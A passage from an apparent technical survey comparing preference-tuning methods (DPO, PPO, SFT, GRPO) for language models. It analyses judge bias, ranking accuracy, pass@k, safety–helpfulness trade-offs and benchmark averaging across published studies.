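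If the published percentages all refer to the same judgments, we can calculate $b$ and $c$ from them, apart from rounding. For DPO, $b$ is about 20% and $c$ about 10% with the simple prompt, compared with about 18% and 15% with the concise prompt. GPT-4 therefore disagreed with the volunteers more often with the concise prompt, but its win rate was more accurate because the disagreements were better balanced. For SFT with the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose the PPO baseline in about 24 of roughly 28 disagreements, far more than chance would explain.

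GPT-4's preference for long and repetitive summaries may account for this. In one published pair, the PPO summary repeats the phrase "make them happy", and the DPO summary is much shorter. The concise prompt reduced the bias against both DPO and SFT but did not remove it. Researchers can estimate and correct for such a bias if they have human labels on some of the pairs.

A comparison of methods depends on the gap between their win rates, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. DPO's win rate was 15 points higher than SFT's by the volunteers' judgments. By GPT-4's judgments, it was 20 points higher with the simple prompt and 22 with the concise one. The concise prompt brought each win rate closer to the human one, but it raised DPO's more than SFT's, so the gap moved slightly further from the human gap.

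These differences are too small to show that GPT-4 exaggerated DPO's lead. The human gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points and an interval from 4 to 26, which includes both of GPT-4's figures. Comparing GPT-4 and the volunteers on the same pairs removes some of the noise, but GPT-4's excess of 5 or 7 points over the human gap still has a standard error of 5 or 6. The check supports GPT-4's ranking of DPO above SFT but leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

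Rafailov and colleagues picked the concise prompt for their main results because it matched the volunteers' judgments better overall, so they used the same judgments to select the prompt and to validate it. The match might have been poorer on a fresh sample. The main results also compare DPO and PPO with human-written references, and GPT-4's biases may be different there than against a PPO baseline.

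### A later check by majority vote

In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared human choices with those of a newer judge. MaPPO is a variant of DPO that also uses reward-model scores. It multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by the difference between the two answers' scores, which lies between 0 and 1. When the two answers score almost equally, training does little to lower the probability of the rejected one.

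Human raters compared answers to 1,000 prompts from two versions of a 7B Qwen model, one tuned with DPO and the other with MaPPO. Five raters judged each pair, and MaPPO won a prompt if at least three preferred its answer. It won 59.4% of prompts, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 62%. When GPT-4.1 compared the same two models, MaPPO won only 52.9%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so this result is compatible with a tie.

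The 6.5-point difference suggests that GPT-4.1 missed much of what people noticed, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of prompts on which a majority preferred MaPPO, and a majority vote magnifies small preferences. If every rater prefers MaPPO with probability $q$ on every prompt, independently of the others, the majority prefers it with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

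If $q$ is 55%, the result is 59.3%, almost exactly the published 59.4%. Individual raters and GPT-4.1 would then differ by only about 2 points, well within sampling error. If instead all five raters always agreed on a prompt, voting would change nothing and the individual preference would also be 59.4%. Real raters fall somewhere between these cases, and we would need their individual votes to determine where.

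The same problem affects a comparison with the DPO paper, which counted each volunteer's judgment separately. If those judgments were also independent, a five-person vote would raise the volunteers' 58% preference for DPO over PPO to about 65%. The two improvements may therefore differ in size, even though 58% and 59.4% are similar.

The prompts may differ too. Lan and colleagues appear to have drawn the raters' prompts from their training set, and they do not state which prompts GPT-4.1 judged. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, another GPT-4 version compared both models with an older GPT-4 and gave the DPO model a 45.5% win rate and the MaPPO model 59.2%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that MaPPO would beat DPO in 63% of direct comparisons. GPT-4.1's 52.9% is much lower, so either the prompts and judges strongly affect the result or the Bradley–Terry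 model fits these preferences badly.

### Ranking accuracy

Testing a tuned model on preference pairs takes less compute than other evaluations because the model doesn't have to generate answers. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The only judges it needs are the people or models that labelled the pairs. Chen and colleagues measured it for models tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, and most scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

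The scores can be this low even though DPO trains on this kind of pair, because its loss depends on how the probabilities have changed relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and after training they are −58 and −55. The log-ratios are now +2 and −5, so DPO has moved both answers in the right direction, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.40. But the trained model still ranks the rejected answer higher, since −55 is greater than −58.

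Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model's log-probability is $c$ higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the example, $c$ is 10 and the threshold is 0.31. For long answers $c$ can exceed 100, and at 100 the threshold is 0.00005. A 2.8B model they trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs when its validation loss was lowest.

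The KL penalty explains only a little of this failure. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer answer $y_w$, the exact solution of the DPO objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha$ at 80% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the last factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million, which is enough to correct any pair with $c$ below 13.9. On one dataset with several ratings per pair, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically give a ranking accuracy of 93% to 99%. The four tuned models they tested on that dataset scored 40% to 42%. Length lowers these scores because preferred answers tend to be longer and every extra token reduces an answer's probability. Averaging the log-probability over tokens raised the scores to 53% or 54%, still close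 to chance.

Ranking accuracy can nevertheless track the win rate early in training. Chen and colleagues followed the 2.8B model and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. At first, both measures rose. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. The win rates stayed between roughly 63% and 66%, a range not much wider than the standard error of 2 points.

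A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because the win rates varied much more. Chen and colleagues changed the weight of the reference model's term in the DPO loss. When the weight was large, the tuned models stayed close to the reference model, and those with higher ranking accuracy also had higher win rates. When it was small, the models fitted the preference pairs better but wrote worse answers.

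The two measures diverge partly because ranking accuracy covers only the answers in the dataset, while a win rate depends on what the model writes. Lan and colleagues give an example with two correct answers to a simple arithmetic problem. The original model's log-probabilities were −14.3 for the preferred answer and −43.4 for the other. After DPO they were −121.5 and −443.2. The pair counts as correctly ranked both times, although the preferred answer has become far less likely. A developer can therefore use ranking accuracy as a quick check while the model is still close to the reference model, but beyond that point can tell whether the model is improving only from the answers it generates.

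## PPO against DPO, scored by reward models, GPT-4 and unit tests

The DPO paper left open whether DPO beats a carefully tuned PPO. Volunteers only slightly preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, and GPT-4's preference changed with the prompt. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods again on chat, safety and programming tasks, using models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. A reward model and GPT-4 scored the chat answers, and unit tests scored the programs. DPO clearly beat SFT on chat, but on one programming benchmark it solved none of the problems, while SFT solved 15%.

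They also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the current model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

### Chat answers

For the chat task, Xu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. They scored the tuned models' answers with an OpenAssistant reward model not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 100 test prompts, showing each pair in both orders and counting it as a tie if the two verdicts differed. The win rates below count each tie as half a win.

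| | Reward score | Win rate against SFT | Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 68.5% | 65.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 70.5% | 64% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Both instruments ranked PPO first and all three preference methods above SFT. When GPT-4 compared PPO with DPO directly, PPO won 42 prompts, tied 28 and lost 30, a win rate of 56% with ties counted as half a win. The standard error is about 4.2 points and the 95% interval is 48% to 64%, so this comparison alone does not rule out the two methods performing equally well.

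Human judges gave a similar result. PPO won 45% of comparisons, tied 26% and lost 29%, a win rate of 58% if ties count as half. The human verdicts matched GPT-4's 60% of the time, compared with about 35% if both had chosen independently at these rates.

Iterative DPO's reward score is closer to PPO's than to DPO's, but GPT-4 barely distinguished it from DPO. With only 100 prompts, this discrepancy could be chance. Alternatively, iterative DPO may have picked up biases that the OpenAssistant model shares, since it was trained on one reward model's labels.

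The reward gaps are hard to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, PPO's lead of 0.186 over SFT would imply a win rate of about 55%, but its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 72.5%. Unless the published scores are on some other scale, the reward model and GPT-4 give very different estimates of how much PPO improved the answers.

### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. For example, a program meant to print the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at zero. It would pass a test with the list 2, 5, 4 but fail one with −3, −7, because it would print 0 instead of −3. Programs usually have to pass every test to count as correct, so the score depends on how well the inputs are chosen, and it doesn't measure how readable the code is.

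The usual summary is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ generated programs is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the expected score on that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose model A has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others. Both score 20% on pass@1, but on pass@5 model A scores 67% and model B still scores 20%. A large $k$ in pass@$k$ therefore favors models that try varied solutions.

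The choice of $k$ can reverse a ranking. Before Xu and colleagues improved their PPO training, their PPO model solved more CodeContests problems than the SFT model within 10 attempts (4.3% against 0.9% at pass@10), but fewer within 1,000 (7.7% against 12.0% at pass@1,000).

The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) shows a milder version of the same pattern. Reinforcement learning on programming problems raised pass@1 from 68.6% to 75.9%, but pass@8 only from 85.1% to 87.4%. Much of the gain probably came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve within eight attempts.

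Xu and colleagues used the 10@1k measure for their main CodeContests results. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and the evaluators run them on the public tests in the problem description. They then submit 10 programs to the hidden tests, and the problem counts as solved if at least one passes.

### Where DPO lost to SFT

The programming experiments used Code Llama models. On APPS, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the starting model generated five programs per problem, and the tests separated the correct programs from the incorrect. If none was correct, a solution from the dataset became the preferred answer. On CodeContests, plain DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

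| Problems solved | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 34B, 10@1k | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| APPS introductory, 7B, pass@5 | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B, pass@5 | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B, pass@5 | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO scored below SFT at every model size, including on the two harder APPS levels. PPO's advantage grew with model size, but at 7B PPO scored slightly below SFT on all three levels. Preference methods that beat SFT in dialogue can therefore score below it on unit tests.

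Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets of code after one pass through the CodeContests data. They offer a small example of how this can happen. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each and never gives answer C, and the only training pair prefers A to B. If the tuned model gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is

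$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A model that gives A 10% and C 90% therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody said C was good. PPO's objective rules this out because the KL penalty is infinite if the model gives an answer that the reference model never gives.

Real reference models give almost every text some probability, so the example shows a weakness in the loss but not how often it matters. The starting model seems to matter a lot. When Xu and colleagues applied DPO to a 13B Code Llama without SFT, it solved 0.24% of APPS problems, compared with 12.8% when they applied DPO after SFT. With PPO, the model solved 13.8% without SFT and 15.1% after SFT.

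The chat and programming comparisons differ in task, base model and source of training signal as well as in scoring method, so they don't establish that unit tests detected a defect in DPO that GPT-4 and the reward model missed. PPO learned from human preferences through a reward model in the chat task and directly from test results in the programming tasks. DPO may work better for chat, where a slightly unusual answer can still be useful, than for code, where one wrong token can break a program. Separating these explanations would require, for example, GPT-4's judgments of the same programs that the tests scored.

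The quality of the PPO implementation also matters. Xu and colleagues normalized the advantages (estimates of how much better an answer scored than expected), used larger batches and gradually updated the reference model toward the model being trained. Together these changes raised the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 18.0% to 44.4%. Without them, PPO would have finished well behind both SFT and iterative DPO. On chat, the same changes raised the reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

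### Safety rates and helpfulness

The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They evaluated answers with the SafeRLHF project's reward model for helpfulness and its cost model for harm. The safety rate is the share of answers that the project's evaluation model classifies as safe. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the project's chat model.

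| Llama 2 7B | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after SFT on general instructions | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after SFT on general instructions | 99.5% | 1.69 |
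| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Changes to the training data alone raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points, so a safety rate reported for DPO means little without a description of that data.

The last filtering step raised safety by 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than 5 points. It left only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, so every remaining label was about safety. A PPO model trained on data filtered the same way scored −8.04 on helpfulness and often refused to answer. A model that refused every request would have a perfect safety rate, so the safety rate should be reported with a helpfulness score.

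Iterative DPO and PPO show this most clearly, since choosing between them by safety rate alone would favor the less helpful model. Iterative DPO has a slightly higher safety rate, at 99.9% to PPO's 99.5%, but PPO scores 4.65 points higher on helpfulness. On the older Llama 1 7B, iterative DPO was again slightly safer, at 100.0% to 98.6%, and less helpful.

In their main comparison with PPO, Xu and colleagues used the DPO model with the 95.8% safety rate. Another DPO model, with a helpfulness score of 2.46, was more helpful than the PPO model in that comparison but much less safe. PPO after further SFT scored better than this second DPO model on both helpfulness and safety, so using it instead would not have changed the winner. But leaving it out makes DPO look less helpful than it could be.

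### Evaluation models that share their training labels

Xu and colleagues kept the evaluation models out of training, so no method could directly exploit their individual errors. But the SafeRLHF evaluation models presumably learned from the same labels as PPO's reward model. If the annotators tended to mistake a confident tone for helpfulness, both reward models would learn that mistake, and tuning against one would raise the score from the other.

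We can write the training score as $q + s + e$ and the evaluation score as $q + s + e'$, where $q$ is quality, $s$ is the error that both models share, and $e$ and $e'$ are their separate errors. We assume that all four are independent and normally distributed, that each model's total error has the same variance as quality, and that half of that error variance is shared. Selecting for a high training score then raises $s$ half as much as $q$, so a third of the gain in the evaluation score is spurious, compared with half of the gain in the training score. Holding out the evaluation model therefore removes the spurious gain from $e$ but not from $s$.

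DPO is also trained on these labels, so the shared error can inflate its scores too. The comparison with SFT on general instructions is probably the most vulnerable to this error, because the SFT model wasn't trained on the labels. PPO's scores may also be inflated more than DPO's if PPO optimizes harder. The evaluation model for chat came from a different project, but Xu and colleagues don't report what data it was trained on. The human judgments are the better check for chat.

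Good accuracy on existing preference pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model will help produce a better language model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore tuned language models against different reward models and collected human preferences on the results to find out which cheaper metrics best predict the outcome of tuning. Tests avoid errors in preference labels, but *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they need a program that can verify the answer, which open-ended tasks lack.

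### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not consistently reproduced PPO's lead. For *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained 2B Gemma models in more than 3,500 runs. On HH-RLHF, a 7B Gemma judge preferred DPO to SFT in 69% of comparisons and PPO to SFT in 59%. The study's DPO was online and collected new preferences during training. The result therefore reverses Xu and colleagues' order for PPO and DPO methods that use fresh answers, but does not contradict evidence that offline DPO is weak.

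Each of these win rates comes from 200 prompts, so the 10-point gap has a standard error of nearly 5 points if the results are independent. The judge was also only about 70% accurate. If its errors were random, a true win rate of 80% would appear as 62%, so the real gap could be larger. Systematic errors, however, could have created the gap. The win rates were still a useful check on the reward scores, because some models earned high rewards while repeating the same output.

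Test results can also depend on model size and answer format. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT beat DPO by 54.4% to 49.1% at 1.5B, but DPO won by 83.9% to 76.4% at 7B. Some of the 7B gap came from answer format, since the SFT model would have gained 3.9 points under more flexible answer extraction. An untuned 3B model scored 10.7% with strict extraction and 62.9% with flexible. Li reports no win rates, so the study can't show whether a judge would have ranked the methods the same way.

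Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that measures each answer's reward against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. After training on mathematics, the models scored 53.7%, 58.7% and 58.1% respectively on MATH500, which has 500 problems with checkable answers. After training on chat prompts with a reward model, they scored 38.2, 50.4 and 54.3 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. Both online methods scored well above offline DPO on the two benchmarks, but online DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO on MATH500 and behind it on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, online DPO scored higher than GRPO.

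The training prompts mattered more than the choice of online method. All the tuned models below were trained with online DPO, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval answers. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

| Training prompts | MATH500 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.8 | 32.0% |
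| Mathematics | 58.7% | 34.9 | 36.2% |
| Chat | 35.0% | 50.4 | 62.8% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2 | 78.8% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1 | 65.6% |

Chat training nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval win rate but cut its MATH500 score by about a quarter. This is stronger evidence of a conflict than Xu and colleagues' results, because both scores describe the same tuned model. The two benchmarks still use different prompts, so the judge did not necessarily misjudge any answer. The model's chat answers may well have improved while it got worse at mathematics. Training on both kinds of prompt avoided most of the loss.

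A single setting can cause smaller conflicts between metrics. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO reached its highest AlpacaEval win rate with $\beta$ at 0.01, a weak constraint. At that setting, it scored 1.5% lower on standard tests than MMPO, the method the paper proposes. With an 8B Llama 3 model, the best win rates were close, at 64.5% for DPO and 63.4% for MMPO.

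The loss on tests is avoidable. *Rufus-Air* ends with reinforcement learning against a reward model, which its developers chose over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own answers. This stage raised the Arena-Hard v2 win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while scores on the monitored instruction-following and mathematics tests moved by at most 1.3 points. Tests had shown that an earlier attempt with unfiltered prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, so the developers removed the faulty examples before the final run, which also penalized long answers.

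## PPO against DPO on eleven benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested different models on chat and programming. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues instead scored every tuned model on the same eleven benchmarks. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2, and used the same preference data for DPO and PPO.

The preferences came from five datasets. The Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena datasets contain public votes, and HH-RLHF contains the choices of hired annotators. GPT-4 labelled the other two, Nectar and UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. The Chatbot Arena dataset was already smaller than that.

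| Category | Benchmarks | What decides the score | Weight of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU (exam questions) | Fixed answers | 1/6 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (varied puzzles) | Fixed answers | 1/12 |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Unit tests, pass@10 | 1/12 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions that invite false beliefs) | Two trained classifiers | 1/6 |
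| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | A toxicity classifier; GPT-4 detecting refusals | 1/12 |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval | GPT-4 as judge for AlpacaEval; rules for IFEval | 1/18 |

Only the two AlpacaEval scores are win rates, and the AlpacaEval 2 score is the length-controlled version. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum word count. The benchmarks have different weights in the overall average because Ivison and colleagues averaged the benchmarks within each category and then averaged the six categories.

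### Where PPO's lead came from

PPO finished ahead of DPO overall on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

| | Stack Exchange | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Coding | +4.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
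| Truthfulness | −2.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +2.2 | −2.5 |
| Safety | +0.6 | +12.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.7 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Overall | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

Coding is the only category in which PPO led on every dataset. PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

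Even on the Arena data, PPO lowered the model's safety score, from 91.8 after SFT to 79.4. It led DPO only because DPO lowered the score further, to 67.3. The same DPO training raised instruction following from 44.2 to 50.8. On instruction following alone, the Arena votes ranked second among the five datasets for DPO, behind UltraFeedback. People voting in the Arena may prefer an answer to a refusal even when a safety test rewards the refusal, though these scores aren't enough to confirm it.

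The overall lead of 0.7 points is small. Each figure comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. If we treat the five datasets as a random sample, the 95% interval for the lead is about 0 to 1.4 points. An engineering choice can change the score by a similar amount. In one test, increasing PPO's batch of prompts eightfold shortened training from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the overall score by 0.6 points.

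The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 with the Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a gap about nine times PPO's average lead. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports similar sensitivity for a newer 1B model, OLMo 2. The SFT model scored 42.1 on TruthfulQA. DPO raised that to 44.4 with a general preference dataset and lowered it to 41.6 with one about code.

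### A judge's preference inside a flat average

PPO's average lead over DPO on instruction following is only 0.1 points, but it led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Since the category average covers three benchmarks, PPO must have trailed DPO by a combined total of about 3 points on the other two, AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval.

IFEval probably accounts for much of that loss. In their appendix, Ivison and colleagues follow one PPO model through three passes over its training prompts. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge, rose throughout. Its score on IFEval, which uses rules, peaked after half a pass and then declined. GSM8K peaked after one pass, and MMLU hardly moved. The main experiments stopped after one pass, when IFEval was already declining.

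The KL penalty had a similar effect. Weakening it raised AlpacaEval 2 scores, which were highest at the weakest penalty tested, but could greatly reduce GSM8K scores. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this happens because the reward models learned from GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval. They warn against relying only on benchmarks like AlpacaEval. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, called the PPO models "extremely yappy" despite their high length-controlled scores in an *RLHF roundup* for his newsletter, Interconnects.

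### Two reward models, two winners

Ivison and colleagues also tried larger reward models. They trained one 70B reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a mix of about 260,000 comparisons from six datasets, then tuned Tülu 2 13B against each with PPO.

| 70B reward model trained on | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best of 16 | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
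| UltraFeedback | 26.7 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 67.0 |
| Mixed data | 31.6 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 67.5 |

After PPO, the model tuned with mixed data scored 4.9 points higher than the other with the judge but 6.5 points lower on the mathematics test. Two checks that take less compute would not have predicted this. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the two reward models scored almost the same, at 73.6 and 73.9. When they selected the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the rankings with the judge and on the mathematics test were both the reverse of those after PPO.

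Shared preferences between the reward model and the judge don't fully explain the result. GPT-4 labelled all of the UltraFeedback data but only about half of the mixed data, yet the mixed data produced the higher AlpacaEval score. The mix did contain about twice as many GPT-4 labels in total, though. It also included almost 7,000 mathematics examples, so the fall on GSM8K wasn't simply due to a lack of mathematics data.

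### How an average picks a winner

Write $\Delta_c$ for PPO's lead in category $c$ and $w_c$ for the weight of that category, with the weights adding up to one. The overall lead is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \sum_c w_c \Delta_c$$

With the six categories weighted equally, PPO's average lead is 0.7. DPO was ahead mainly in truthfulness, and PPO's average lead across the other five categories is 1.3. DPO would win overall if truthfulness had more than about 34% of the weight, instead of 17%, and the other categories shared the rest equally. A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably choose such a weight.

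Grouping the benchmarks has a similar effect, because each benchmark in a larger group counts for less. Switching to the reward model trained on mixed data raises the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points, which adds 0.27 to the overall score, and lowers the GSM8K score by 6.5, which subtracts 0.54. If all eleven benchmarks counted equally, the switch would add 0.45 and subtract 0.59, so the two changes would nearly cancel.

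Equal weights also don't give the categories equal influence, because some scores vary much more than others. Across the ten tuned models, factuality stayed between 54.9 and 56.0, while safety ranged from 67.3 to 93.4. Differences in safety can therefore determine the overall ranking, which differences in factuality will rarely do.

One alternative is to count the categories each method wins, though this gives a 0.2-point lead the same weight as a 12-point lead. On the Arena data, DPO wins four of the six categories, but PPO has the higher average because of its 12.1-point lead in safety. DPO also wins four categories on Nectar and again has the lower average. Counting and averaging usually agree when one model is far ahead. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports both average rank and average accuracy, and its model leads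 the other Italian models on both, with a margin of more than 15 points in accuracy.

Inconsistent scoring on individual benchmarks also affects the average. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma 4 scored 45.7% on one benchmark when a program extracted the answer from its text, and 86.6% when it was scored by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. On a benchmark with a weight of 1/12, that difference would move the overall score by 3.4 points, about five times PPO's lead over DPO.

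The same problem occurs inside single benchmarks, whose scores are averages over subjects. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and found that removing questions from overrepresented subjects substantially changed the overall scores on benchmarks where performance was uneven. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found pairs of models with similar overall accuracy but different strengths, and found that rankings changed with the subject or skill tested.

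### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence

Developers of open models now often use DPO followed by reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* (2024) used this order and released a model from each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that write out their reasoning before answering, and published scores for every stage.

Their preference pairs covered up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judgment of the individual answers. The last stage used an algorithm based on GRPO, without a KL penalty. Programs scored the answers on mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language model scored chat answers from 0 to 1. Chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts.

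The first table follows the 32B model. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 750. AIME is a mathematics competition, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, LiveCodeBench tests the programs a model writes, IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder, and PopQA consists of questions about obscure facts.

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning (3.1) |
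|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

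Each 7B figure is the mean of three evaluation runs. The averages in both tables are calculated from the published scores and include eight benchmarks not listed here.

| Olmo 3 Think 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
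| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

AlpacaEval and IFEval conflict again. At both sizes, DPO raised the judge's score, by 9.5 and 6.7 points, but lowered both rule-based measures of instruction following by 2 to 3 points. Repeated evaluations of the same model have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, so chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain these changes. Treating the two benchmarks as interchangeable measures of instruction following would be a mistake.

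The trade-off between judge scores and mathematics scores does not recur at the DPO stage, where AIME and LiveCodeBench rose along with AlpacaEval, possibly because the preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning. Earlier recipes could cause large losses on other benchmarks. According to *OLMoE* (2024), DPO raised an older 7B OLMo model's AlpacaEval 1 score from 70.9 to 83.5, while GSM8K fell from 25.0 to 9.0 and BBH from 35.7 to 16.6. The 1B model in the same comparison gained on AlpacaEval without losing points on GSM8K or BBH.

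Reinforcement learning reversed the pattern in the 32B model. IFEval and IFBench rose sharply, while AlpacaEval fell back to exactly its SFT score, even though a language model had scored the chat answers during training. At 7B, AlpacaEval rose by 1.5 points, which is within the noise. These results don't show whether DPO or reinforcement learning is better, because reinforcement learning started from the DPO model and used different data.

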